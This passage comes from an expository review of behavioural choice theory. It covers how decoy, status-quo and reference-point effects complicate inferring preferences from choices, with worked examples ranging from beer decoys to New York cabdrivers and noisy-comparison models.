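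The third lottery works like a decoy, because it moves the choice from the first lottery to the second without being chosen itself. But in a choice between the first and third, the person takes the third, as the shortlist method requires. The theory cannot explain an attraction effect in which the decoy loses to both other options. Freeman also proves that choices that fit both this theory and Ok and colleagues' model satisfy WARP, so no choice reversal can fit both.

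### Choices from only some menus

With ten options, there are 1,013 menus with at least two members, far more than an experimenter could offer anyone, but some conclusions require very few of them. The choices c(x,y,z) = x and c(x,y) = y are enough to rank the target above the decoy under limited attention, and the competitor above the target under Lleras and colleagues' assumption. Huber and colleagues' retested students saw these two menus.

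A partial record of choices can seem to fit a model that it refutes. In *Bounded rationality and limited data sets*, de Clippel and Rozen (2021) argue that observed choices fit a model only if an observer can fill in choices for all the menus the person never faced without violating the model. Their example for limited attention has six observed choices.

| Menu | a, e | e, f | a, b, d | a, d, e | b, d, e | b, e, f |
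|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | e | f | d | a | b | e |

An observer can find a ranking and consideration sets that explain all six choices and satisfy the attention restriction among these menus. But no choice from the missing menu {b,d} would also satisfy the restriction. Removing d from {a,d,e} changes the choice from a to e, so a ranks above d. The person takes d from {a,b,d}, so they must have overlooked a there. Removing an overlooked option doesn't change the choice, so they would take d from {b,d}. Similarly, removing b from {b,e,f} changes the choice from e to f, so e ranks above b. The person takes b from {b,d,e}, so they must have overlooked e and would take b from {b,d}. De Clippel and Rozen note that earlier tests of limited attention would have accepted these data.

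Inferences also become less precise when choices from some menus are unobserved. If a person takes a from {a,b,d,e} and b from {a,b}, limited attention implies that a ranks above d or e, but the observer can't tell which. With two overlapping menus, the observer may not even know which choice reveals a preference. Suppose a person takes a from one menu and b from another, and both menus contain a and b. The person's choice from the options common to both menus must differ from at least one of these choices. If it is not a, then a ranks above some option that only the first menu contains. If it is not b, then b ranks above some option that only the second contains. An observer who hasn't seen the choice from the common options knows only that at least one of these rankings holds.

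These either-or conclusions make the model hard to test. De Clippel and Rozen show that checking limited attention against an arbitrary collection of menus is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast in every case. Testing becomes easy if the data include the common part of any two menus whose choices violate WARP. The shortlist method is also hard to test in general, but becomes easy to test if the data include all pairs and every menu of three whose pairwise choices form a cycle. Lleras and colleagues' model is easy to test on any collection of menus. An observer builds a ranking from the top, much as in the standard test for rational choice.

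Dutta and Horan give conditions for testing the shortlist method on incomplete data. They illustrate the problem with an example in which a soft-drink company replaces its Kola with New Kola, which beat both Kola and a rival, Pep, in a blind taste test. Pep's customers then switch to a third brand, Regal, instead of New Kola. The company wonders whether bringing back Kola alongside New Kola would attract them.

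The observed choices are Pep from {Kola, Pep, Regal} and Regal from {New Kola, Pep, Regal}. Suppose New Kola eliminates Pep in the first round and Kola eliminates Regal. By the second criterion, customers prefer Pep to Kola, Regal to New Kola, and New Kola to Kola. This fits both observations, and customers would buy New Kola if all four drinks were on sale. But the observations also fit if Kola eliminates nothing and customers prefer Regal to both Kola and New Kola, in which case they would buy Regal from the four.

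The company could avoid the expense of relaunching the old drink by first asking Pep's former customers to choose between Regal and the old Kola. If they take Regal, Expansion implies that they would also take it from all four.

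## Reference points that can be observed or calculated

In the four-menu example, Ok and colleagues' model and the constraint model of Kıbrıs and colleagues rank the target and the competitor in opposite orders, and an observer who cannot see the reference cannot tell which ranking is right. In some settings, though, the observer can identify the reference. It may be an option the person already owns, or the observer may be able to calculate it from the options' attributes or the person's past choices.

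### A known status quo

The status quo is the option a person keeps by doing nothing. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Behavior*, describe a 1989 experiment in which Jack Knetsch gave some participants a mug and others a candy bar, then let them swap at no cost. About 90% of each group kept what they had. A group that started with nothing split roughly evenly between the two.

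If the groups were alike, at most 10% of people would have given up the mug and at most 10% the candy bar, so at least 80% would have kept whichever object they received. Only a choice made without a status quo shows which object these people like better.

In 2005, Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok proposed a model that uses choices made both with and without a status quo, and Apesteguia and Ballester restate it. The person has a complete ranking of the options and also a stricter standard for when one option is clearly better than another. An option must rank higher to be clearly better, but ranking higher is not enough. Without a status quo, the person takes the highest-ranked option on the menu. With a status quo, the person switches only to a clearly better option, and takes the highest-ranked of these if there are several. Someone who ranks the mug above the candy bar, but doesn't find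 it clearly better, keeps whichever one they already have.

Choices without a status quo satisfy WARP and reveal the reference-free ranking. The observer can then learn what each status quo rules out by giving the person an option and offering a higher-ranked one in exchange. If the person refuses, the status quo has ruled out the higher-ranked option. With ten options, 45 choices from pairs without a status quo and 45 such offers are enough to recover everything in the model, if the model is correct.

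An observer can check this by testing several axioms. WARP must hold among choices made with the same status quo. *Status-quo Bias* requires that if the person chooses an option under any status quo, or under none, they choose only that option when it is the status quo. Under *Status-quo Irrelevance*, a status quo that loses to everything else on the menu does not affect the choice. *Dominance* covers larger menus. If the person gives up s for y alone, and would take y from a larger menu without a status quo, they also take y from that menu when s is the status quo.

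The four-menu example shows how much the extra information matters. Suppose two observers see the same choices but record different starting points.

| Menu | Choice | Status quo in record A | Status quo in record B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | x | z | z |
| x, y | y | none | y |
| x, z | x | none | z |
| y, z | y | none | z |

In record A, the choices without a status quo rank y above x above z. Since the buyer gives up z for x when y is also available, x must be clearly better than z, and y must not be clearly better than z. Ok and colleagues infer the same ranking. The new prediction is that a buyer who owns the decoy, z, will refuse to exchange it for the competitor, y.

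In record B, the buyer gives up z for x in one pair and for y in another, so both are clearly better than z. The choice from the full menu then shows that x ranks above y. The buyer keeps y when offered x because x is better than y, but not clearly better. This is the ranking from the constraint model of Kıbrıs and colleagues. Each record identifies the whole ranking, and an observer who knows what the buyer started with does not have to choose between the two models. Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou's lottery tickets provided this kind of information, but each subject chose only once.

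Masatlioglu and Ok's 2014 model lets a status quo rule out options in less regular ways, through the psychological constraints that Kıbrıs and colleagues later adopted. Apesteguia and Ballester start from a still more general model, with a separate ranking for each status quo and another for choices without one. It requires only that choices that share a status quo satisfy WARP. These choices identify each ranking only among options at least as good as the status quo, because the status quo is always on the menu and the person never chooses anything worse.

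If a person's rankings under different status quos are unrelated, the person may pay a little to swap a mug for a candy bar and then pay again to swap it back. *Status-quo Bias* rules this out, since anyone who would return to the mug would have kept it. But the final choice can still depend on the starting point. Apesteguia and Ballester let each choice become the next status quo and add a condition that makes the final choice independent of the starting point. Under the axioms for status quo bias, this condition leaves a single ranking, so the status quo no longer affects any choice.

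### The worst level of each attribute

In most decoy experiments nobody owns an option at the start, but the experimenter knows each option's attributes. Tserenjigmid (2016), in *Essays in Behavioral Decision Theory*, calculates the reference from these. It consists of the worst level of each attribute on the menu, and no single option needs to have all of them. If m₁ and m₂ are the worst levels on menu S, the value of an option a is

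V(a) = f(u₁(a₁) − u₁(m₁)) + f(u₂(a₂) − u₂(m₂)).

Here u₁ and u₂ give the utility of each attribute, and f converts an advantage over the worst level into value. Tserenjigmid assumes that f is strictly concave (diminishing sensitivity), so the same difference between two options counts for less when both are far above the worst level.

Suppose each attribute's utility equals its level and f is the square root function. Let the target be x = (5, 1), the competitor y = (1, 5.5) and the decoy z = (4, 0).

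| Menu | Worst levels | Value of x | Value of y | Value of z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 1 and 0 | 3 | 2.35 | 1.73 | x |
| x, y | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2.12 | – | y |
| x, z | 4 and 0 | 2 | – | 0 | x |
| y, z | 1 and 0 | – | 2.35 | 1.73 | y |

These are the choices in the four-menu example. The decoy lowers the worst level of the second attribute from 1 to 0, so x and y each gain one unit of advantage. For x, this is the first unit above the worst level, and it adds 1 to x's value. But y was already 4.5 units above the worst level, so its value rises by only 0.22.

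Choices from pairs reveal a ranking here. When neither option is better on both attributes, each has the worst level of one attribute and gains only on the other. The person therefore compares f(u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)) with f(u₂(y₂) − u₂(x₂)). Since f is increasing, the person chooses the option with the larger advantage, which is also the one with the higher u₁ + u₂. The totals are 6 for x, 6.5 for y and 4 for z, so the ranking is y, x, z, as in Ok and colleagues' model.

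It is less obvious that this sum measures what the person really prefers. The sum favours y over a more balanced option, (3, 3), by 6.5 to 6, and the person chooses y when only those two are available. If someone adds an option at (0, 0), the person values (3, 3) at 3.46 and y at 3.35, and so switches to (3, 3). The sum ranks the options as choices from pairs do, but an observer who thinks people should judge attributes from zero would rank (3, 3) above y. The model does not determine which ranking is right.

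With enough data, an observer can also recover how the reference point affects choices. Tserenjigmid proves that once the units are fixed, a person's choices determine u₁, u₂ and f uniquely. This requires choices among options at every combination of attribute levels, far more than four menus. In Ok and colleagues' model, even a complete record of choices leaves the criteria largely undetermined.

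Because the reference is calculated, the model predicts which third options can cause a reversal. An option that the person does not choose can change the choice only if it lowers the worst level of at least one attribute. In the example, a third option whose first attribute is at least 1 makes the person switch to x only if its second attribute is below about 0.98. An option at (0, 0), worse than both x and y, lowers both levels and leaves y ahead by 3.35 to 3.24. Adding (0, 5), a decoy for y, to the full menu has the same effect on the worst levels and returns the choice to y. Tserenjigmid cites an experiment by Teppan and Felfernig in which opposing decoys cancelled out in this way, and one by Masatlioglu and Uler in which reversals were less likely when the third option was worse than both others.

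The same calculation produces the compromise effect. If (5.5, 0), which is better than x on the first attribute and worse on the second, replaces the decoy, x becomes the middle option. The worst levels are again 1 and 0, and the person chooses x. Tserenjigmid shows that the two effects are equivalent in this model, whereas a consistent preference for middle options does not fit Ok and colleagues' model.

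But Castillo's evidence against the weights explanation counts against this one too, because diminishing sensitivity also implies that people care less about differences in an attribute when a decoy extends that attribute's range downwards.

For this calculation, the observer must also know the whole menu, including options that nobody would want. Tserenjigmid applies the model to saving. Suppose someone earns $60 this year and $40 next year, pays no interest on loans, values both years equally and has a square-root f. With unlimited access to next year's income, they spend $50 in each year. If they can borrow at most $20, they can still spend $50 in each year, so the standard model predicts no change. But the limit leaves them at least $20 to spend next year, which raises the worst level for that year from $0 to $20. Tserenjigmid's model therefore predicts that they cut this year's spending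 to $40.

The model would lose all of this predictive content if the reference could be any option on the menu, as Kıbrıs and colleagues showed for reference models in general. Tserenjigmid proves that specifying the utility function does not prevent this, even when the function is a very simple one that multiplies losses by a fixed number and leaves gains unchanged. Such a theory can fit any choices except those in which a person picks an option when another is better on every attribute.

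### Salience and categories

In the salience theory of Pedro Bordalo and colleagues, the reference point is the menu's average price and average quality. People give extra weight to the attribute on which an option stands out more from the average, and less weight to the other. Adding an option changes the averages and therefore the weights, so the theory can also produce attraction and compromise effects.

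According to Tserenjigmid, the theory restricts reversals too little. If a decoy that beats the competitor on one attribute causes a switch, the theory implies that making the decoy worse on that attribute still causes the switch, even once it is worse than both other options. This implication conflicts with Masatlioglu and Uler's results.

Andrew Ellis and Yusufcan Masatlioglu treat salience as a form of categorization. The reference point sorts options into categories, such as those that stand out for quality and those that stand out for price, and the person uses a different utility function for each category. Loss aversion is similar, with gains and losses as the categories.

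### When a reference model can fail

Blow and Crawford (2026), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, ask what an observer can learn about gains and losses from a consumer's purchases without assuming a particular formula for utility. The menu is everything the consumer can afford at the day's prices, and the reference point is a quantity of each good. In their model, utility is the sum of consumption utility, which depends only on what the consumer gets, and gain–loss utility, which also depends on the reference point. They find that this model fits almost any purchases unless two conditions hold.

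The observer must be able to predict the reference point precisely from the available data. Otherwise, the observer can explain any set of purchases by assuming that the consumer always expected exactly what they bought. Suppose the consumer values each unit gained relative to that expectation at the good's lowest price in the data, and each unit lost at its highest. When the consumer moves along the budget line, the goods they give up and the goods they get have the same total price. The loss is worth at least that price and the gain at most that price, so no change makes the consumer better off.

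Sensitivity must also be constant, meaning that the reference point's exact position does not affect the ranking of bundles within a regime. A regime is a set of bundles that have the same goods above their reference levels and the same goods below. For a cabdriver who expects to work seven hours and earn $150, earning more in less time falls in one regime, and earning less in more time falls in another.

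If sensitivity can vary, each reference point may have its own utility function, much as each status quo can have its own ranking in Apesteguia and Ballester's general model. The data can then refute the theory only if choices with exactly the same reference point conflict with each other, and two choices may rarely share one. Blow and Crawford's proof allows preferences to jump between nearby reference points, and they have not determined which data would fit the theory if preferences could not jump. Sensitivity also varies in Tserenjigmid's model, but the data can still refute that model because the same u₁, u₂ and f apply under every reference point.

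When both conditions hold, the choices within each regime must be consistent in the ordinary sense. The consumer must also have no reason to prefer an affordable bundle in another regime, where their ranking may be different. Loss aversion takes care of this second requirement, because a bundle in another regime is then no more attractive than the ranking in the chosen bundle's regime would make it. Earlier applications had all assumed that the value of one good is independent of the quantity of another, but Blow and Crawford do not need this assumption.

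These conditions are enough to test the model but not to isolate a reference-free ranking. Suppose the observer adds some amount per dollar to consumption utility and subtracts the same amount per dollar from gain–loss utility, for both gains and losses. Total utility changes only by an amount that depends on the reference, which the consumer cannot affect, so every choice stays the same, but the ranking by consumption utility alone may change. So even with a known reference, an observer needs a further assumption to say what the consumer would want if gains and losses did not matter.

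### New York cabdrivers

Economists have argued about cabdrivers' reference points since 1997, when Colin Camerer and colleagues estimated that New York drivers worked shorter hours on days when they earned more per hour. They suggested that drivers tend to stop once they reach a daily earnings target. Henry Farber later estimated the targets as hidden quantities and found them too unstable to be useful. Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng replaced the hidden targets with averages from the drivers' own records and obtained stable estimates from the same data. Blow and Crawford suggest that Farber's estimates may have been unstable because hidden targets can fit anything, so the other assumptions determine the result.

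The researchers reanalyse Farber's trip sheets, which cover 584 shifts by 21 drivers between June 1999 and May 2001, with 6 to 72 shifts per driver. They study each driver separately, so they do not assume that drivers share the same preferences. The two goods are earnings and leisure, and the hourly wage determines which combinations a driver can have.

The test depends on how Blow and Crawford define this wage. Drivers spent about 25% to 40% of their shifts waiting for passengers. If waiting counts as work, the budget lines for different days all meet at zero hours and never cross, so no driver can violate WARP. Blow and Crawford instead treat waiting as a fixed cost and divide earnings by the hours spent driving. The lines then cross often, but the test relies on drivers having little control over how long they wait.

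With this definition, 14 of the 21 drivers violate WARP. Each of them chose different combinations of earnings and leisure on two shifts, although both combinations were available on both shifts. The violations are small by the Afriat efficiency index, a standard measure of how far the budgets must shrink to remove them. Shrinking the budgets by less than 2% is enough even for the least consistent driver.

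The researchers use either the driver's average hours and earnings on all other shifts or the hours and earnings of the previous shift as the reference point. Some versions also account for the weather or the time of day. Drivers may care about a target for hours, earnings or both.

A model with a reference point can fit more patterns than one without, so a good fit alone is weak evidence. Blow and Crawford therefore measure how closely a driver's choices fit each model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtract the probability that random choices on the same budget lines would fit it exactly. The score is near 1 when the model is restrictive and the driver's choices still fit it, and near 0 when the model does no better than chance. The table gives scores for four drivers, assuming targets for both hours and earnings. Scores for models with a reference point are approximate lower bounds.

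| Driver | Shifts | No reference | Average of other shifts | Previous shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 37 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 13 | 0.19 | 0.71 | −0.09 |
| 17 | 10 | −0.01 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

Driver 2's choices fit all three models exactly, so the most restrictive model gets the highest score. Driver 12's choices fit exactly only if the reference is the average of other shifts.

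With averages as references, the reference model scores higher for six drivers and lower for eight. The other seven, who have the most shifts, can't be used to compare the models, because the researchers simulated random choices, found none that fit either model, and set both scores to zero. Of the eight drivers with lower reference-model scores, seven satisfy WARP exactly, so the simpler model was certain to score higher for them. Five of those seven have ten shifts or fewer and may have satisfied WARP by chance. Among the seven drivers who violate WARP and can be compared, the reference model scores higher for six. Blow and Crawford also compare the models for the eight drivers who have more than ten shifts and usable scores, and the reference model scores higher for five of them.

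On average, neither the reference model nor the model without a reference is clearly better. The reference model's score is higher by 0.029 with targets for both hours and earnings (p = 0.58) and by 0.051 with an hours target alone (p = 0.45), but lower by 0.010 with an earnings target alone (p = 0.82). When the reference is the previous shift and only hours matter, the model without a reference does better by 0.064 (p = 0.04). Dropping the assumption that earnings and leisure have independent values improves both models' scores.

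Blow and Crawford conclude that hours targets matter more than earnings targets, which earlier work emphasized. The evidence for this is weak, because almost all of the 0.051 average advantage of hours targets comes from driver 1, whose 39 shifts fit the model with an hours target perfectly. Without this driver, the average advantage is about 0.003.

The results for individual drivers also depend on how the researchers calculate the reference. Driver 12 appears to have targets when the reference is the average of other shifts, but fits the model worse than chance when it is the previous shift. If researchers chose whichever reference fitted each driver best, the model would become harder to test, as it is when the reference is hidden. Researchers can also ask people what they expect, as Crawford and other colleagues did with cabdrivers in a field study published in 2025.

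## Choice frequencies: noisy comparisons and random reference points

The models so far assume that a person always makes the same choice from the same menu. But people who see a menu twice often choose differently, as did many of the students Huber and colleagues retested. Kibris and colleagues cite experiments by Berkowitsch, Mohr and their co-authors in which the attraction effect appears in the repeated choices of a single person. An observer with such data has a probability for each option on each menu, and can ask whether the variation helps reveal the person's ranking.

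### Why no mixture of rankings is enough

The usual way to model variable choices is to suppose that a person's ranking varies at random, or that members of a group have different rankings. Such a mixture obeys regularity, because any ranking that puts x above both y and z also puts x above y. This holds for any number of rankings with any probabilities, as long as the probabilities stay the same when z joins the menu. Jena, Lodi and Sole (2021) point out in *On the estimation of discrete choice models to capture irrational customer behaviors* that some statistical models can approximate any such mixture. Even these models can't reproduce the results of a 1992 experiment in which Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered people Minolta cameras.

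| Camera | Share with two cameras | Share with three cameras |
|---|---|---|
| $170 | 50% | 22% |
| $240 | 50% | 57% |
| $470 | – | 21% |

The $240 camera gains 7 percentage points when it becomes the middle option. One way to account for this is to add non-rational customers, who don't maximize anything, to the mixture of rankings, as Gerardo Berbeglia's generalised stochastic preference model of 2018 does. For example, four types of customer reproduce the table exactly: 28% always buy the second most expensive camera, 22% like the $170 one best, 29% like the $240 one best, and 21% prefer whatever costs most.

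But we can't tell from the table how many customers are non-rational. The shares also fit if only 7% always buy the second most expensive camera, 50% like the $240 one best, 22% like the $170 one best, and 21% rank the $470 one first and the $170 one second. It's also unclear what customers prefer if they always buy the second most expensive camera. These ambiguities matter less for prediction, which is what Jena and colleagues use the model for. In sales data from a chain of grocery and drug stores, allowing for non-rational types improved predictive accuracy by 12.5% on average. They warn that such a flexible model can easily pick up accidental patterns when data are scarce.

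### A stable ranking seen through noise

Alternatively, the person may have one ranking but have trouble working it out. Natenzon (2019), in *Random Choice and Learning*, explains context effects as the best choices an imperfectly informed person can make when some options are easier to compare than others. His model produces both the attraction and the compromise effect, and he illustrates it with data on frogs' mating choices. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, build on this idea and specify which options are hard to compare.

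In their model, each pair of options gives the person a noisy signal about which is better. The signal is

s = ±1 + ε/√τ,

where the sign is positive if the first option is better, ε is a standard normal error, and τ measures how easy the comparison is. From a pair, the person chooses the better option with probability Φ(√τ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is one half when τ is zero, and it approaches certainty as τ grows.

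How easily people can compare two options depends on the trade-offs between them. Shubatt and Yang measure this by dividing the difference in value between the options by the sum of their absolute differences on each attribute, all in units of value. The ratio is 1 if one option is at least as good on every attribute, and falls towards 0 as advantages and disadvantages cancel out. In one of their examples, a phone plan at $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte costs $55.45 for someone who uses 10 gigabytes. A plan at $11 plus $3.45 saves this person $9.95, and a plan at $32 plus $1.60 saves $7.45. The savings are similar, but the ratio is 0.99 for the $11 plan and 0.15 for the $32 plan, because the $32 plan requires weighing an extra $21.05 in fees against $28.50 saved on data.

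The beers from 1982 fit this scheme well. If a point on the quality rating is worth 5 cents to the buyer, the competitor is worth 20 cents more than the target. But the ratio for this pair is only 0.11, compared with 1 for target and decoy and 0.58 for competitor and decoy.

### What the buyer learns from the decoy

Suppose first that the buyer sees for certain that the target beats the decoy, and has no idea how the competitor compares with either. Before looking, the buyer considers every order of the three beers equally likely. Three orders remain:

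- target, competitor, decoy
- target, decoy, competitor
- competitor, target, decoy

The target comes first in two of these rankings and last in none, while the competitor comes first in one and last in one. A buyer who wants the highest expected value therefore takes the target every time, although the same buyer would have chosen at random with only two beers on the shelf. The buyer has learned that the target is better than the decoy, but has learned nothing comparable about the competitor.

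If the buyer also has evidence in favour of the competitor, it must outweigh the advantage the decoy gives the target. On its own, this evidence makes the competitor k times as likely to beat the target as to lose to it. A first place counts as 1, a middle place as 0 and a last place as −1, with equal spacing because Shubatt and Yang assume a symmetric prior distribution of values. The three orders that rank the target above the decoy have weights 1, 1 and k, so the target scores 2 and the competitor scores k − 1. The buyer therefore takes the competitor only if k is above 3, whereas any k above 1 would be enough without the decoy.

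This works only if the buyer's signals reveal nothing beyond the order of the options. A buyer who learned exactly how much better the target and the competitor each were than the decoy could subtract one figure from the other, and would no longer need to compare the target and the competitor directly.

The table applies the model to a buyer who truly ranks the competitor first and the decoy last, and who always sees that the target beats the decoy. The last three columns show the target's shares as percentages.

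| Chance of choosing the better beer from the pair | No decoy | Decoy, with no information on competitor against decoy | Decoy, when the buyer would take the competitor over it 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 97% | 64% |
| 75% | 25% | 56% | 38% |
| 90% | 10% | 20% | 15% |

Every row violates regularity, although the buyer's ranking never changes. The decoy's effect shrinks as the competitor becomes easier to compare with it. If the buyer were certain that both beers beat the decoy, the decoy would have no effect.

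### What pairs identify

In a pair, errors are equally likely in either direction, so a buyer chooses the better option more than half the time. Three pair frequencies are enough to rank three beers. If the buyer usually takes the competitor over the target and the target over the decoy, the ranking is y, x, z, whatever they choose from the full menu. Ok and colleagues' model gives the same ranking for the four-menu example.

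Shubatt and Yang prove that an observer who has choice frequencies for pairs across the whole range of attribute levels can recover the relative weights of the attributes and the function that turns the ratio into a choice probability. *Random Choice and Differentiation* (He and Natenzon, 2023) obtains a similar result with another measure of distance between options. Apart from the choice of units, pair frequencies alone determine both the utility of each option and how hard it is to trade one off against another. A frequency near one half can mean that two options are almost equally good or that they are hard to compare, and the observer needs other pairs to tell which.

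He and Natenzon's formula also describes a group of people who have different tastes and make no errors. When 60% of choices from a pair go to the competitor, it may be the better beer for everyone or for only 60% of people. Distinguishing these cases requires choices that include a third option. If adding a decoy raises the target's share, differences in taste alone can't explain the increase.

### When a decoy should matter

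The rows of the table show the account's main prediction, that a decoy matters most when the target and competitor are hard to compare. In the last column, the decoy adds 24 points to the target's share when the buyer compares the two correctly 60% of the time, but only 5 points when the buyer does so 90% of the time.

Shubatt and Yang's own experiments support the part of the theory about pairs. Across their three kinds of choice, people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on a repeated problem when its trade-offs were hardest than when they were easiest. For goods with several attributes, their model accounts for 70% of the predictable variation in choices, compared with 56% for the best of the rival models they fitted. The experiments did not include decoys, so for those Shubatt and Yang rely on earlier work, including the 2014 reply by Huber and his co-authors,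 according to which the decoy effect is weaker when people know the setting or have clear preferences. This agrees with the prediction, but only loosely, since under almost any theory a decoy would have little effect on someone with a clear preference.

Some older results are harder to reconcile with the model. When Frederick and colleagues replaced percentages with wheels, the target's share of choices from the pair moved closer to one half. We would expect this if wheels make gambles harder to compare, but then the decoy should have mattered more. Instead its effect vanished, although people seem to have recognized the decoy as inferior.

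The position of the decoy raises another problem. In the beer example, a decoy at $1.80 rated 30 and a decoy at $2.20 rated 50 are both plainly worse than the target. They are also equally hard to compare with the competitor, however much a rating point is worth, because one decoy differs from the competitor by twice as much as the other in both price and quality. The model therefore predicts the same effect from each. Across the products in Huber and colleagues' experiment, however, decoys that widened the range of quality helped the target about three times as much as decoys that only added a price level. The other products may not have had quite these proportions, and the groups were small, but the gap is wide. Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that their measure treats every case of dominance as equally obvious, which may explain the discrepancy.

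### Better informed, but worse evidence

In this model, an observer should trust the choice from the pair more than the choice from three, even though a buyer who sees the decoy has more information. The next table covers the buyer who gets the pair right 60% of the time and would choose the competitor over the decoy 85% of the time. It shows how often this buyer takes the target when the target is really better and when the competitor is.

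| Menu | Target is better | Competitor is better |
|---|---|---|
| Target and competitor | 60% | 40% |
| Target, competitor and decoy | 78% | 64% |

Without the decoy, the buyer is 1.5 times as likely to take the target when it is better as when it is worse. With the decoy, the ratio falls to 1.2, because the buyer now tends to take the target in either case. If each beer is equally likely to be the better one, the buyer chooses the better beer 57% of the time with the decoy, down from 60% without it. But taking the competitor despite the decoy is slightly stronger evidence that it is better than taking it from the pair, because the buyer is about 1.6 times as likely to do so when the competitor is better as when it is worse.

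The buyer is reasoning sensibly. If third options turned up at random, some would be better than the competitor, so learning that the target beats the third option would rightly count in the target's favour. But in the table the decoy is always the worst of the three, as it usually is when an experimenter or a shop has added it on purpose. The buyer allows for the third option being better than the competitor, which the menu's designer has already ruled out. An observer who knows how the menu was made can correct for this, and one who doesn't should put more weight on choices from pairs.

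### A reference point that varies

Kibris and colleagues explain the same kind of data without assuming that people make errors. In their earlier model, the most noticeable option is always the reference. In the random version, each option a has a weight w(a) and becomes the reference with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of the menu. The person then chooses the best option according to the ranking that goes with that reference. The rankings may differ, but being the reference never hurts an option, so if the person prefers x to y under some other reference, they also prefer x to y when x is the reference.

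One of their examples is close to the four-menu example, with probabilities in place of single choices.

| Menu | Target | Competitor | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| x, y | 1/3 | 2/3 | – |
| x, z | 1 | – | 0 |
| y, z | – | 1 | 0 |

The weights are 1 for the target, 2 for the competitor and 3 for the decoy. In the pair {x,y}, the person chooses whichever option is the reference, so they choose the competitor two-thirds of the time. In the full menu, the decoy is the reference half the time, and the person then chooses the target. They also choose the target when it is itself the reference, which happens a sixth of the time, so they choose it two-thirds of the time overall.

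The noisy-comparison model cannot produce this table. A person who never chooses the decoy over the competitor must be certain that the competitor is better than the decoy, and equally certain that the target is. The person then learns nothing about either option from the decoy, so the target's share should stay at one third. Offering a choice between competitor and decoy, which experimenters have seldom done, would therefore again help to distinguish the theories. Many repetitions would be needed to tell whether the probability of choosing the competitor is exactly 1 or 0.95, but even at 0.95 a large effect would be hard to attribute to noise unless the target and competitor were very hard to compare.

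Choices from the pair {x,y} also have different meanings in the two models. If comparisons are noisy, the competitor's two-thirds share means that it is better than the target, whereas in the random reference model it means only that the competitor is twice as likely as the target to be the reference. In this example, the observer can identify the person's preferences under each reference. The person ranks the target first and the competitor second when the target or the decoy is the reference, and reverses the two when the competitor is the reference. As in the general model with a fixed order of noticeability, the choices do not show which of these rankings an adviser should use.

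Kibris and colleagues prove that menus of two and three options are enough to recover every relative weight that the data can identify. In the example, choices from the pair give the target a weight of 1/2 relative to the competitor. Adding the decoy raises the odds of target against competitor from 1/2 to 2, and the increase of 3/2 is the decoy's weight relative to the competitor. If one option is chosen every time, its weight remains unknown. If someone always follows one fixed ranking, their choices reveal the full ranking but give no information about reference points.

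These weights predict choice shares in larger menus. Suppose a second decoy for the target, also with weight 3, joins the other three options. It must add the same amount to the odds as the first decoy did, so the odds rise from 2 to 3.5 and the target's share rises from 67% to 78%. If the menu instead already contains a decoy for the competitor, adding z must multiply the odds by 4, as it does in the pair. If the competitor's decoy has weight 2, the target's share rises from 20% to 50%.

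Kibris and colleagues identify the same preferences without an exact formula for the weights, assuming only that every option has some chance of being the reference and that this chance falls as the menu grows. In both versions, removing an option can lower another's share only if nobody ever chose the removed option, so a decoy that even 2% of people choose, as in the original experiment, would refute them. Kibris and colleagues suggest fixing this by assuming that the person occasionally keeps the reference instead of choosing the best option.

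### Ranks within each attribute

Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, do without both an overall ranking and a reference point. In their additive rule, each attribute a ranks the options on the menu, and the person pays it an amount of attention γ(a) between 0 and 1. If V is an option's rank from the bottom, its choice probability on a menu of n options is the average over attributes of

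γ(a) × V ÷ (1 + 2 + … + n).

Whatever probability remains goes to choosing nothing.

Adding a decoy widens the target's lead over the competitor on price from one place to two, because the decoy ranks between them. On quality, the decoy ranks last, so the competitor's lead over the target stays at one place. With attention of 0.6 to price and 0.9 to quality, the probabilities are as follows.

| Menu | Target | Competitor | Decoy | Nothing |
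|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | 35% | 40% | – | 25% |
| x, y, z | 30% | 27.5% | 17.5% | 25% |

When the decoy is added, the target overtakes the competitor, which Basu Mallik and colleagues call the attraction effect. But the target's own share falls, so regularity still holds. Under this rule, no option can gain share when a third joins a pair. The option ranked first on an attribute gets two thirds of the attention that attribute receives in a pair, but only half in a menu of three. The option ranked second gets one third in either case. The rule therefore explains a change in the odds of choosing the target over the competitor, which a mix of people with consistent preferences could also produce, but not the gain in share that Huber and colleagues reported. It also predicts far too many purchases of the decoy.

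The rule can't produce the compromise effect. A related rule, which multiplies attention across attributes and distinguishes only the top option on each, satisfies regularity as long as the attributes stay the same. It produces an attraction effect only if the decoy also changes which attributes the person considers relevant.

Both rules require unusual data. To identify attention and the ranking on each attribute, the observer needs choices from single options and from pairs, made when only one attribute is relevant. Basu Mallik and colleagues suggest that online shops can collect something like this when customers filter products by delivery time or rating. For beer, the observer would learn which option is cheaper, which is better rated and how much attention each attribute gets. To rank the target and competitor, the observer would then have to decide whether a buyer who gives less attention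 to price cares less about it or is overlooking something that matters.

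## Statistical choice models in which options change each other's utility

The models so far start from an account of how a person chooses, which determines what an observer could infer. Machine-learning researchers usually start with thousands of recorded choices and look for a formula that predicts the next one. In some of these formulas, the options on a menu raise or lower each other's utility, but each option also has a base utility of its own. Sorting the options by base utility might recover the reference-free ranking.

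### From the logit model to effects between options

The standard formula is the logit model, which also underlies many reward models trained on annotators' choices. It gives each option j a utility u(j), and the probability of choosing j from menu S is

P(j | S) = exp(u(j)) ÷ the sum of exp(u(k)) over all options k in S.

In the logit model, the probability of choosing x divided by the probability of choosing y is exp(u(x) − u(y)). This ratio doesn't depend on any other option, so the model satisfies IIA.

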